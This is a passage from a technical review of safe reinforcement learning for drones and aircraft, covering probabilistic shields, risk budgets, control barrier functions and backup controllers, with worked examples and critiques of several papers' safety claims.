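The safer action in 4A has a risk of 0.1, so the calculation uses 0.1 for 4A when the drone is in 3A. With a limit of 0.05, the shield allows north from 3A and blocks east. With a limit of 0.1, it allows both.

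The program looks only $h$ steps ahead because almost any small risk becomes a near certainty if the drone flies forever. But the horizon has to be long enough to include the danger. With $h=1$, going east from 3A would appear risk-free, because the possible crash is two moves away.

Koenighofer and colleagues test this kind of shield on a grid where the wind displaces the drone with a probability of 0.05 at each step, using a horizon of 20 steps. Without a shield, the policy learned to take the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it still flew between them but kept slightly further away, learned faster and earned more reward. With a limit of zero, it took a long detour and earned less reward than with the other two limits. A limit of 0.03 blocks any move where one gust would cause a crash, because a gust has a probability of 0.05, but it can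 allow a move where a crash would take two gusts in a row, which have a probability of 0.0025.

### How an acceptable risk adds up

The shield runs the same test at every step. The test is based on the drone flying as safely as possible after the current action, but the shield doesn't force the policy to fly that way.

Koenighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a four-step task in which the total probability of failure must stay below 0.1. At each step the policy can take a safe action or a risky one, and it can afford the risky one only once. Suppose the risky action fails 8% of the time. Its risk is below 0.1 at every step, so the shield always allows it. A policy that takes it four times fails with probability

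$$1-0.92^4\approx0.28$$

The difference grows on longer flights. Suppose a drone comes to 20 gaps between buildings, each with a 4% crash risk and a safe way round. A shield with a limit of 0.05 lets it fly through every gap. If it takes them all, its chance of crashing somewhere is 56%, about eleven times what a designer would expect if they read the limit as covering the whole flight.

The test can also let the drone enter a state where no action passes. With a limit of 0.095, the shield allows the drone to go east from 3A, because the risk is 0.09. Nine times out of ten, the drone arrives in 4A, where even the safer action has a risk of 0.1, so the shield blocks every action.

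Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge that their shield can fail to meet the overall specification. They still prefer it to permissive policies, an older approach that accounts for past risks. Permissive policies are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, because they restrict a drone for risks it has already survived. The authors' preference makes sense if the aim is to keep each decision reasonable. But if the operator has promised that at most 5% of flights will crash, the shield has to account for the risks taken earlier in each flight.

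### Carrying the remaining risk in the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by adding a risk budget to the state. The drone starts with a budget $p$, the highest crash probability that the operator will accept for the whole flight. In each state $s$ with remaining budget $q$, the policy chooses action probabilities $\pi(a)$ and a budget $\alpha(s')$ for every possible next state. The shield requires

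$$\sum_a\pi(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s')\le q,\qquad \alpha(s')\ge\beta(s')$$

where $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest crash probability achievable from $s'$. The average budget therefore can't increase, and every state receives enough budget to continue safely.

A crash state needs a budget of 1, because its crash probability is 1. If the average budget starts at $p$ and never increases, the probability that the drone reaches a crash state is at most $p$. The theorem holds for flights of any length, both during and after training.

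In the four-step task, the policy starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes the risky action and survives, the remaining budget $\alpha$ must satisfy $0.08\times1+0.92\,\alpha\le0.1$, so $\alpha$ is at most 0.022. The policy can then take the risky action again with a probability of at most about 27%.

The same rule lets the drone enter 4A without getting stuck. With a budget of 0.09 in 3A, it can go east by assigning a budget of 0.1 to 4A and nothing to 4B, since $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0=0.09$. With a budget of 0.05, it can still go east on five flights out of nine and north on the rest, whereas the earlier shield, with the same limit of 0.05, always blocked east. CMDPs randomise in the same way, with the same drawback for the flights that do go east.

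Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, with exact values of $\beta$, the best policy under the budget method's shield earns as much reward as any policy that meets the overall limit. With approximate values, its reward approaches this optimum as the approximation improves, provided that some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires.

Ordinary value iteration computes $\beta$ by starting from zero and working upwards, so stopping early underestimates the risk. After one round on the drone's grid, for example, going east from 3A appears to have no risk. The team uses interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound.

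In tests on grid worlds, a data-buffer task and a version of Pac-Man, PPO with the shield stayed within safety limits of 0.1% to 5% throughout training. The largest model had over 100,000 states. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a high reward in every task. As in the drone demonstration, though, only the shielded method had a model of the dangers.

Shielding needs a known model, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a strong assumption. In the drone example, if moves go as planned only 80% of the time instead of 90%, the true risk of going east from 3A is 0.16, but a shield using the 90% figure would still calculate the risk as 0.09.

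A shield that tracks the risk budget also needs more storage than one that uses only the current state. For this reason, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) considers memoryless shields, which adjust the policy's action probabilities based on the current state alone. They therefore can't account for the risk a particular flight has already taken. In the four-step task, a memoryless shield that allowed the risky action freely at the start would have to restrict it later, even on flights that had not taken that action.

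### ProSh: a shield with learned costs

If no model is available, a program can try to learn the risks from experience. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) combines a risk budget with a cost critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the policy's choice would exceed the budget on average, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimate. With a budget of 0.05 in cell 3A, ignoring discounting, the shield would change a policy that always goes east into one that goes north 44% of the time.

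The safety of this method depends on the critic. If the critic estimated the cost of going east at 0.04, the shield would not intervene, and the true risk would remain 0.09. The theorem allows for such errors. With starting budget $x_0$ (provided that it is large enough for the safest action), cost discount factor $\gamma_c$ and largest critic error $\Delta_b$, the expected cost satisfies

$$C\le x_0+\frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c}$$

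With $\gamma_c=0.99$, an error of 0.001 raises the bound by 0.2, or 20 percentage points if a crash has a cost of 1. Keeping the extra term below half a percentage point would require the critic to be accurate to within 0.000025 for every action in every state, including states the drone has rarely visited.

The bound also limits only expected discounted cost, a weaker requirement than the model-based method's limit on crash probability. ProSh is proven to achieve optimal reward only in deterministic surroundings, which excludes the windy grid. When an action can lead to several states, ProSh gives each state the minimum budget it needs plus an equal share of any surplus. In the model-based method, the policy chooses which states get more budget.

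The experiments used six simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with three training runs per task. In two running tasks with a speed limit, ProSh stayed within its cost limit throughout training. In two tasks about circling inside a boundary, it stayed within the limit after a short initial period. Results were weaker in the remaining tasks, where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, which is the closest match to a drone flying among obstacles. ProSh was safer than most of the alternatives there, but its cost sometimes exceeded the limit in the version with the simpler robot. The only method that was always safe in these tasks earned very little reward. These results support ProSh as a way to reduce violations during training, but the team's claim that it guarantees safety during training depends on a level of accuracy that they didn't show their networks had.

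### A shield for hypersonic flight

Most shielding experiments use grids or games. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies shielding to a simulated aircraft cruising at an altitude of 35 km and a speed of 2,500 m/s. The model covers motion in a vertical plane and has four state variables: altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass. The program divides their ranges into about 10,000 cells. The policy chooses from 20 actions, which combine five angles of attack with four throttle settings.

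Six soft constraints set upper and lower limits on altitude, speed and flight-path angle. The aircraft may leave this range, and the reward then encourages it to return. Five hard constraints represent physical failure:

- dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air, must stay below a maximum
- the load on the airframe must stay below a maximum
- the heating rate must stay below a maximum
- the Mach number must not exceed 15
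- the Mach number must not fall below 4

Only the hard constraints determine which actions the shield blocks. The program repeatedly removes any cell in which every action would break a hard constraint or lead to a cell already removed. This is the same backward computation as in the drone example, but without an opponent because the model has no wind.

The shield also affects what the policy learns. Q-learning, the algorithm used here, keeps a table of the estimated long-term value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in each cell, and updates it with

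$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s')}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s')$ contains only the actions allowed in the next cell. If the maximum included forbidden actions, the policy might head for a cell because of a high value that it could never obtain there. Rastgoftar also makes the policy prefer allowed actions close to the previous one, which reduces abrupt changes in the controls.

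The weak point is applying results computed for cells to the aircraft itself. The program checks each action from one representative state per cell, but an aircraft that starts elsewhere in the cell might end up in a different place. The program can also miss slow changes. If the representative state moves only a short distance, it may still be in the same cell, and the program then treats the aircraft as if it hadn't moved.

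For example, the lowest throttle setting is 25%, so the aircraft burns at least 3 kg of fuel a second at cruise, from a starting mass of 12,000 kg. The wings produce lift under every available action, so the aircraft must eventually exceed its load limit as its mass falls towards zero. It therefore can't satisfy the hard constraints forever from any state. The program can still find cells that appear safe forever, but only because the cells don't capture the gradual loss of mass. This doesn't matter on a short flight, but the cells could also fail to capture a climb towards a pressure or heating limit.

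Rastgoftar's claim that the shield guarantees safety therefore applies to the table of cells, not to the continuous model of the aircraft. The training procedure includes a reset for hard-constraint violations, which a reliable shield would make unnecessary. The evidence is one simulated flight that started with too steep a flight-path angle, returned to the desired range and broke no hard constraint. This shows that the method can work, but not how often it fails. Rastgoftar lists uncertainty and larger aircraft models as future work.

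### How the number of states grows

A model with $n$ variables and $k$ values for each has $k^n$ states. The four-variable hypersonic model, with ten values per variable, has 10,000. If the program stores one bit for each of 20 actions in each state, the table of allowed actions takes up 25 kilobytes. With ten values per variable, the 12-variable quadrotor model has a trillion states, and its table would need 2.5 terabytes. Halving the width of every cell makes the hypersonic model 16 times larger and the quadrotor model 4,096 times larger. Koenighofer and colleagues report that the best shielding methods can handle billions of states, so even a crude quadrotor model would be hundreds of times too large.

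Designers can often leave out variables that don't affect safety. For example, a shield that prevents collisions with buildings doesn't need the delivery address in its model. In Pac-Man, each coin doubles the number of states because it can be present or gone, but a shield against ghosts can ignore all the coins. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues kept their model to just over 100,000 states this way. A drone's shield still has to include velocity and tilt, because both affect safety.

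Each additional aircraft multiplies the number of possible states. On a grid of 100 cells, two drones have 10,000 combinations of positions and five have ten billion. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly et al., 2021) compares one central shield with several smaller ones, each of which monitors only some of the agents at each step. Both kept the agents safe during learning, but the smaller shields scaled better with the number of agents.

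A finite-state shield suits slow decisions such as which corridor to enter or which altitude to take. A policy that commands thrust and body rates usually needs a filter that works with continuous equations.

### When no shield exists

Sometimes the backward computation removes the starting state. The specification is then unrealisable, which means that the surroundings can force a violation whatever the aircraft does. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, give a small example in which the surroundings choose a whole number $x$ and the controlled system chooses a whole number $y$:

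$$\square\big[(x<2\to\bigcirc(y>1))\ \wedge\ (x\ge2\to y<x)\big]$$

For example, a drone that flies at whole-number levels might have to follow two rules. If other traffic is below level 2, the drone must be above level 1 at the next step. If the traffic is at level 2 or higher, the drone must be below it. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but they conflict when the traffic moves from level 1 to level 2. The drone must then be above level 1 and below level 2, and no whole number satisfies both.

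The team's program looks for such traps automatically. It makes a copy of the specification for each of the first $k$ steps and searches for moves by the surroundings that cause a violation whatever the system does. For $k=2$ the question is

$$\exists\,x_0,x_1\ \ \forall\,y_0,y_1:\quad \neg(\varphi_0\wedge\varphi_1)$$

where $\varphi_0$ and $\varphi_1$ are the copies for the first two steps. The answer is $x_0=1$, $x_1=2$, which is much easier for a designer to understand than the opponent's complete strategy. Some traps require the surroundings to react to the system's moves, and the program can search for those too. In either case, finding no trap within $k$ steps doesn't prove that a shield exists.

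In the flight-level example, the problem comes entirely from rounding. If the drone could fly at level 1.5, it could stay there and satisfy both rules forever. A coarse model can therefore rule out a shield that a finer one would allow. It can also lead to a shield that fails on the real aircraft.

If a finer model doesn't help, the designer has to accept a weaker guarantee. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement, for example by allowing a small crash probability. The designer could also assume less hostile surroundings, for example that another drone never exceeds a certain speed, but then the guarantee no longer holds if a faster drone arrives.

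A drone can also leave the winning region during a flight, after an unexpectedly strong gust or because the model was wrong. The shield then has no safe action left and needs a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action available. For the drone in cell 4A, the least dangerous action is going north, which has a 10% chance of hitting the building. Some shields instead rely on a recovery policy and check in advance that it can still save the aircraft.

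## Control barrier functions: correcting each command in flight

A finite-state shield looks up its answers in a table, which becomes too large once the model includes velocity and tilt. A control barrier function (CBF) replaces the table with a formula. The designer chooses a function $B$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter then limits how quickly $B$ can fall:

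$$\dot B\ge-\alpha B$$

Here $\dot B$ is the rate of change of $B$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number called a gain. Suppose a drone takes velocity commands and $B$ is its distance from a wall minus a half-metre margin. The condition is a speed limit that tightens as the drone gets closer. With $\alpha=2$, the drone may approach at up to 4 m/s when it is 2 m from the margin, up to 1 m/s when it is 0.5 m from the margin, and not at all at the margin.

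The condition keeps the drone in the safe set because

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\alpha t}B\big)=e^{\alpha t}\big(\dot B+\alpha B\big)\ge0$$

The quantity $e^{\alpha t}B$ therefore never decreases, which means that $B(t)\ge e^{-\alpha t}B(0)$. If $B$ starts positive, it stays positive.

This argument fails if the drone reaches a state where no permitted command satisfies the condition. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025) therefore call $B$ a CBF only if every safe state has at least one permitted command that satisfies the condition. The safe set is then control-invariant, which a distance formula alone doesn't ensure.

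### Why distance needs a second-order condition

A quadrotor's thrust and tilt set its acceleration $a$, not its velocity. Let $r$ be the drone's position minus the position of a stationary obstacle, $v$ the drone's velocity and $R$ the safety radius. The usual barrier is

$$B=|r|^2-R^2,\qquad \dot B=2\,r\cdot v,\qquad \ddot B=2|v|^2+2\,r\cdot a$$

The acceleration doesn't appear in $\dot B$, so no command can change $\dot B$ instantly. The acceleration first appears in the second derivative, so $B$ has relative degree two.

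Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, solve this by applying the barrier argument repeatedly. For relative degree two, the designer defines $\psi=\dot B+\alpha_1B$ and requires $\dot\psi+\alpha_2\psi\ge0$. Written out, this is

$$\ddot B+(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\,\dot B+\alpha_1\alpha_2\,B\ge0$$

If $\psi$ starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative, which means $\dot B\ge-\alpha_1B$. Then $B$ also stays nonnegative, provided it starts nonnegative.

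The filter therefore protects a smaller set than the original safe set. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) points out that, for a mechanical system, this amounts to a safe distance that depends on speed. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments under Acceleration Limits*, gives the corresponding limit on the approach speed:

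$$v_{\text{in}}\le\frac{\alpha_1\,(|r|^2-R^2)}{2|r|}$$

### Changing the command as little as possible

Let $a_{\text{raw}}$ be the acceleration that the policy asks for, and write $k_1=\alpha_1+\alpha_2$ and $k_0=\alpha_1\alpha_2$. The filter solves

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12|a-a_{\text{raw}}|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad 2\,r\cdot a\ \ge\ \beta,\qquad \beta=-2|v|^2-k_1\dot B-k_0B$$

This is a quadratic programme, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, which a small computer can solve very quickly. If the policy's command already satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, with one obstacle and no limit on acceleration, the answer is

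$$a^*=a_{\text{raw}}+\frac{\beta-2\,r\cdot a_{\text{raw}}}{2|r|^2}\;r$$

The correction points directly away from the obstacle. It doesn't affect the sideways part of the command, so the policy can still steer around.

### A braking example

Suppose a drone is 6 m from an obstacle and flying straight at it at 5 m/s, with a safety radius of 0.5 m. If $a$ now stands for acceleration away from the obstacle, then

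$$B=36-0.25=35.75,\qquad\dot B=-60,\qquad\ddot B=50+12a$$

With $k_1=k_0=4$, which corresponds to $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=2$, the condition becomes

$$50+12a-240+143\ge0,\qquad\text{so}\quad a\ge\frac{47}{12}\approx3.9\ \text{m/s}^2$$

If the policy commands the drone to hold its speed, the filter overrides the command and brakes at 3.9 m/s². If the drone can only brake at 3 m/s², the programme has no solution, even though the drone could still avoid a collision by braking steadily at 2.3 m/s², which would stop it before the safety radius. The filter requires more because these gains make it brake hard early on.

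With $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=2.4$ instead, the filter commands 2.7 m/s² of braking at first and never more than about 3.0, which the same drone can just achieve. With $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=3$, it starts braking later and eventually commands about 3.3 m/s², again more than the drone can achieve.

A different problem arises at 7.5 m/s. With the original gains, $\psi=-90+2\times35.75=-18.5$. The drone is already over the speed limit, which is 5.96 m/s at this distance, so the theorem doesn't apply. The programme still has a solution if the drone can brake at 8.7 m/s². But suppose the drone brakes only as hard as the constraint requires at each moment. Then

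$$B(t)=(35.75-18.5\,t)\,e^{-2t}$$

which becomes negative after 1.9 seconds. The drone ends up about 8 cm inside the safety radius, even though steady braking at 5.1 m/s² would have kept it out. A filter can therefore find a solution at every step and still let the drone violate the requirement.

### Vision-based flight with a barrier filter

*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, from a team at Zhejiang University, uses barriers in two ways. During training, the reward includes a penalty for violating a first-order condition:

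$$r_{\text{safety}}=\text{clip}\big(\dot b+\gamma_b\,b,\ -2,\ 0\big),\qquad b=d-d_{\text{safe}}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle and $\gamma_b$ is the gain. The clip function keeps the penalty between $-2$ and 0. This is still a reward penalty and guarantees nothing. It also stops growing at $-2$. With $\gamma_b=2$, for example, a drone 1 m from the margin pays the same penalty for approaching at 4 m/s as at 9 m/s.

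During flight, the policy chooses thrust and attitude 100 times a second from a depth image and the drone's motion. The second-order filter converts each command to an acceleration and corrects it when necessary. Solving the filter's quadratic programme takes 91 microseconds on average and always less than 385, a small fraction of the 10 milliseconds between commands. In complex simulated scenes, the filter intervened in 13% of control steps.

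The team tested each version on 400 simulated flights at each target speed, in eight scenes not used in training. The table shows the percentage of flights that succeeded.

| Version | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier penalty or filter | 62.25 | 67.75 | 56.25 | 43.75 |
| Barrier penalty in training | 84.50 | 94.00 | 52.25 | 37.25 |
| Barrier penalty and filter | 88.75 | 100 | 75.00 | 47.50 |

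The penalty improved results a lot at low speeds but made them slightly worse at 7 and 9 m/s. The team attributes this to the drone's inertia, which makes safety very sensitive to each command. The upper limit on the penalty might also contribute, because it removes the incentive to slow down at these speeds. The filter improved results at every speed, and most at 7 m/s, where a quarter of flights still failed.

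A flight can fail without a collision, because the drone must also finish near the goal. The team believes that most failures at 3 m/s came from drones getting stuck, and that the filter can contribute by suppressing forward motion. The success rates therefore don't show how many collisions the filter prevented or allowed.

The team also compared the barrier penalty with a simpler alternative, an ordinary collision penalty with the safety margin doubled to 0.4 m. Over 160 trials at 5 m/s, the barrier penalty succeeded 92.5% of the time and the wider margin 87.1%. The difference of about nine flights could be due to chance.

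In a separate benchmark of 160 flights per speed, the full system also outperformed four other navigation methods. At 5 m/s, it succeeded on 96% of flights, compared with 56% for the next best method, DiffPhys, a policy trained in a differentiable simulator. At the 9 m/s setting, the success rates were closer, at 57% and 51%, but DiffPhys flew at only about 3 m/s, while the full system averaged 7.6 m/s on its successful flights. Each method used its own sensors and inputs, so the benchmark doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

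The team flew a real quadrotor ten times for each combination of speed and indoor obstacle course. At 7 m/s, all ten flights succeeded on each of the two easier courses, while nine and eight succeeded on the harder ones. In a forest, the drone averaged 7 m/s over more than 35 m, and the highest speed the team reports is 7.5 m/s. The team made no real flights without the filter for comparison.

### Is it provably safe?

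The Zhejiang paper claims that the filter guarantees collision avoidance by projecting commands onto a "provably safe set". The theorem supports this for a point that starts below the speed limit, can accelerate as required, and faces one stationary obstacle at a known position, but the flights don't meet these conditions.

The team tunes the gains $k_1$ and $k_0$ by experiment and requires only that both be positive. But the proof needs real numbers $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ whose sum is $k_1$ and whose product is $k_0$, and these exist only if $k_1^2\ge4k_0$. With $k_1=3$ and $k_0=4$, for example, if a drone just satisfies the condition, $B$ oscillates through zero and the drone enters the safety radius. The paper reports no values for the gains, so readers can't check whether they meet this requirement. While the drone is approaching, a larger $k_1$ requires more braking but a larger $k_0$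 requires less, so the paper's remark that larger coefficients are more conservative is true only of $k_1$.

The filter also does not check that $\psi$ is nonnegative when an obstacle first appears, and it does not limit the acceleration it commands. Without such a limit, the programme always has a mathematical solution, so the filter cannot detect when it commands an acceleration the drone cannot produce.

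The nearest point in the depth image causes the most serious problem. Suppose a drone flies at 7 m/s past a pole 1 m to its side, with another pole 3 m straight ahead. The side pole is the nearest, so the filter ignores the one ahead until it is only 1.67 m away. With the gains from the braking example, the speed limit there is 1.5 m/s. The filter ought to demand maximum braking, but the second-order condition gives

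$$98+3.33\,a-93.3+10.1\ge0,\qquad\text{so}\quad a\ge-4.4\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The condition doesn't require the drone to brake, and even allows it to accelerate towards the pole, because $B$ uses squared distance and would rise again if the drone passed straight through the pole. The condition is reliable only if the drone has stayed within the speed limit all along. In practice the policy observes the second pole and would probably steer away, but the safety would then come from the policy rather than the condition.

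The camera also misses anything outside its field of view. The team trained the system only with stationary obstacles, but it completed 64 of 100 simulated flights among dense moving ones. Most failures involved obstacles that approached from a blind spot. The system also completed all ten real flights with an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s.

The paper defines $r$ as pointing from the drone to the obstacle, but the signs in its constraint formulas are correct only if $r$ points the other way. Applied as printed, with the drone's own velocity and acceleration, the formulas would let the drone speed up towards an obstacle. The filter's good results suggest that the code is correct and the mistake is only in the text.

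The filter clearly makes this policy more reliable, but the paper doesn't establish that the drone is provably safe.

### Many obstacles at once

A filter can avoid the nearest-point problem by including a separate constraint for every obstacle, but the constraints may then conflict. Rahmadiansah notes that the drone may be able to satisfy each constraint individually but not all of them together, for example if one requires it to accelerate left and another requires it to accelerate right.

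Harms and colleagues combine all the constraints into one. Leaving out a scaling step, their composite barrier is a soft minimum:

$$h=-\frac1\kappa\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-\kappa\,\nu_i}$$

where $\nu_i$ is the barrier quantity for obstacle $i$ and already includes the effects of velocity and acceleration. The soft minimum is never higher than the smallest $\nu_i$, so keeping $h$ positive keeps every $\nu_i$ positive. A larger $\kappa$ brings it closer to the true minimum. The composite is also fast to compute. With 1,000 obstacles, a laptop processor took about half a millisecond.

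The drawback is that the drone keeps extra distance from large surfaces, so it stays further from a flat wall than from a thin pole. The real drone builds a map from laser measurements and treats each occupied voxel, a 20 cm cube, as an obstacle. It must stay at least half a metre from each one. With the published settings, a drone hovering equally close to ten voxels reaches $h=0$ at about 1 m from them.

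The team flew a 2.6 kg quadrotor with all sensing and computing on board, using the 400 nearest voxels. In a cluttered hallway, the drone received a constant command to fly forward at 1 m/s. The filter steered it around and over obstacles until it reached a dead end, where it hovered. In a forest with a slight wind, a human operator deliberately tried to crash it. The drone kept the required distance from every mapped obstacle on both flights, even though $h$ dipped slightly below zero in the hallway and often fell below zero in the forest. The extra distance built into the soft minimum probably helped, because $h$ can be negative while every individual requirement still holds.

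The feasibility proof is weaker than these flights might suggest. Harms and colleagues show that the constraints can conflict only in a set of states with zero volume, but their proof takes $\kappa$ to infinity and leaves rotation rates unbounded. Near those states, the drone may have to rotate extremely fast. With a realistic limit on rotation, the filter would therefore fail in a region around them as well.

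### Respecting the limits on acceleration

Rahmadiansah adds acceleration limits to the quadratic programme, so the filter can test whether a solution exists. With one obstacle, it compares $\beta$ with the largest value of $2\,r\cdot a$ that the drone can produce. In the braking example, $\beta$ is 47 and a drone limited to 3 m/s² can reach only 36, so no solution exists.

When the test failed in simulation, the drone flew into an obstacle. A conventional controller followed a path that ran through two of three circular obstacles, and the filter had to steer the drone around them. With acceleration limits between 0.75 and 3 m/s² in each direction, the drone always stayed outside the safety boundary. At 0.5 m/s², the programme had no solution at 352 recorded moments. The simulation then applied the original command, reduced to fit the limit, and the drone went 1.4 m past the boundary, almost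 to the centre of an obstacle. Its average tracking error was the smallest of all the tested limits because it barely left the planned path to avoid the obstacles.

In the successful runs, the drone barely cleared the safety boundary, coming within 0.6 mm of it with the standard settings. This is expected of a filter that changes the command as little as possible. The boundary included a 45 cm margin, so a small error would break the stated requirement but wouldn't cause a crash. The model omitted wind, delay and sensor error, and there were no real flights. Rahmadiansah doesn't prove that a solution will continue to exist during the flight.

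Another approach is to build the limit into the barrier itself. Qi, Yang and Xia (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances*, use

$$b=\sqrt{2\delta\,(|r|-D_s)}-v_{\text{in}}$$

where $\delta$ is the maximum braking acceleration and $D_s$ the safety distance. The square root is the highest speed from which the drone can still stop in time. Because $b$ already contains velocity, its first derivative contains acceleration and a first-order condition is enough. In the braking example with $\delta=3$, the square root is 5.74 m/s, so $b=0.74$ and the drone is safe. The earlier filter had no solution for the same drone. At 7.5 m/s, $b$ is negative, which correctly shows that braking at 3 m/s² can't prevent a violation.

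Both methods still assume that the drone can accelerate in any direction immediately. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) accounts for the time the drone takes to turn its thrust. In the paper's detailed quadrotor simulation, the thrust direction starts to change after 0.047 seconds and then turns at up to 3.05 rad/s. Turning the thrust by 60 degrees therefore takes 0.39 seconds, and a drone moving at 7.5 m/s covers almost 3 m in that time.

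### A barrier for the whole quadrotor

Most quadrotor filters correct the commanded acceleration and leave a separate controller to produce it. Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) object in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* that the safety proof then covers only a simplified model of the drone. A large correction may require a tilt that the attitude controller can't follow, or may even flip the drone over.

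Their filter works with thrust and torque instead. Torque changes the rotation rate, which changes the tilt, which changes the acceleration, so torque first appears in the fourth derivative of $B$. The designer therefore applies the barrier argument four times, with four gains and four starting conditions. Thrust appears earlier, in the second derivative. Liu and colleagues therefore treat thrust as part of the drone's state and have the filter set thrust's second derivative, so that both inputs first appear in the fourth derivative of $B$.

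In 300 simulated environments with 12 to 28 obstacles, the drone never collided, which suggests a collision rate below 1% in similar environments, at 95% confidence. It reached the goal in 261 runs, and in the other 39 it stopped at the edge of an obstacle and stayed there. Such deadlocks are a known weakness of barrier filters. They occur when the policy or planner keeps commanding forward motion, the filter keeps blocking it, and neither searches for another route.

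The real tests consisted of three flights of about 5.5 m past nine cylinders at known positions, with a motion-capture system tracking the drone. All three reached the goal without a collision. The lowest values of $B$ were 0.003, 0.030 and 0.056 m². Liu and colleagues convert the lowest value to a distance of about 5.5 cm, but that is simply its square root. Since $B=|r|^2-R^2$, the clearance is

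$$|r|-R=\frac{B}{|r|+R}$$

All the cylinders had a radius of at least 0.3 m, so the drone came within about 5 mm of the safety boundary. That boundary lay outside the physical obstacle, but 5 mm leaves little room for wind or tracking error.

The fourth-order filter removes one assumption but depends on accurate values for the drone's mass, inertia and thrust. The team also tuned the filter's gains separately for each type of obstacle. The filter and the controller it corrected ran on board 250 times a second, so computing time wasn't a problem.

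### Wind and changing loads

A barrier condition predicts how $B$ will change, so a gust that the model leaves out can make the prediction wrong. Qi and colleagues add a constant push away from nearby obstacles to compensate. (Like the Zhejiang paper, they print formulas whose signs are right only if $r$ points from the obstacle to the drone.) If the disturbance has size $\mu$, they prove that

$$\dot b\ge-\alpha(b)-\frac{\mu^2}{4}$$

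Because of the last term, $b$ can become slightly negative, so the theorem guarantees only that the drone stays within a set somewhat larger than the safe set. They use $\alpha(b)=\gamma_b b^3$. If $\gamma_b=1$ and the disturbance is 1 m/s², for example, $b$ could settle at $-0.63$ m/s, which means the drone is moving 0.63 m/s too fast to stop in time. The proof also assumes that the quadratic programme always has a solution.

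Qi and colleagues tested the filter on policies trained with PPO and SAC to fly a figure of eight around three small spheres. Over 20 simulated tests with disturbances, PPO-Lagrangian averaged seven collisions. The filtered policies had none "when outliers are excluded", but excluding outliers makes little sense in a safety test because the guarantee is supposed to rule out rare bad runs. A real Crazyflie completed the course, even with a fan blowing, but the paper doesn't report measured clearances or the number of flights.

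AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, measure the effect of wind more directly. Their filter stores a large set of possible models, each with a different wind force, for example. At every step, it compares each model's recent predictions with what the drone actually did:

$$E_j=\sum_{\text{last }W\text{ steps}}\big|\text{measured state}-\text{prediction of model }j\big|^2$$

The squared error gives more weight to the quantities the drone measures most consistently. The filter then enforces the barrier condition for every model whose error is within a tolerance $\eta$ of the best model's error. With $\eta=0$ the condition covers only the best model, and with a very large $\eta$ it covers all of them.

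On a Crazyflie, the adaptive filter compared 250,000 combinations of sideways force using the last three steps, or 0.06 seconds of flight. It corrected a conventional controller, not a learned policy. When a fan pushed the drone towards an obstacle as it flew past, a filter with a fixed, windless model let it cross the safety boundary on six of eight flights, while the adaptive filter had no violations in eight. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but eight flights without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. In a hover test, the drone crashed after about eight seconds with the fixed model and hovered for more than twice as long with the adaptive filter. The adaptive filter also kept the drone safe with a weight swinging from a rope, and after the team cut the rope in flight.

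The guarantee holds only if the filter keeps at least one model that does not overestimate safety. The team set $\eta=0$ for the real flights, so the filter kept only the model with the best predictions, which might overestimate safety. The flights therefore support the method, but the guarantee may not apply to them.

A filter designed for the worst case can keep a drone safe but stop it from completing its task. In a simulated course with changing winds and an unknown payload, a robust filter designed for the largest possible disturbance was safe from all 26 starting positions, but only because the drone climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never came back. With the adaptive filter of AL-Sunni and colleagues, the drone reached the goal safely every time. Three other adaptive filters succeeded on 62% to 88% of runs, though they treated the payload as an outside force, while the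 new filter's models included the payload's effect on the controls.

Every collision under those three filters began when the quadratic programme had no solution near an obstacle and the software fell back on the unfiltered command.

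## Reachable sets and backup controllers: keeping an escape open

An aircraft using a barrier filter can reach a state where no available command meets the filter's condition, and by then it may be too late to avoid a collision. Two other methods guard against this by checking, before a command takes effect, that the aircraft will still have an escape afterwards. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes in advance every state from which an escape exists, while the backup-controller method simulates one particular escape during the flight.

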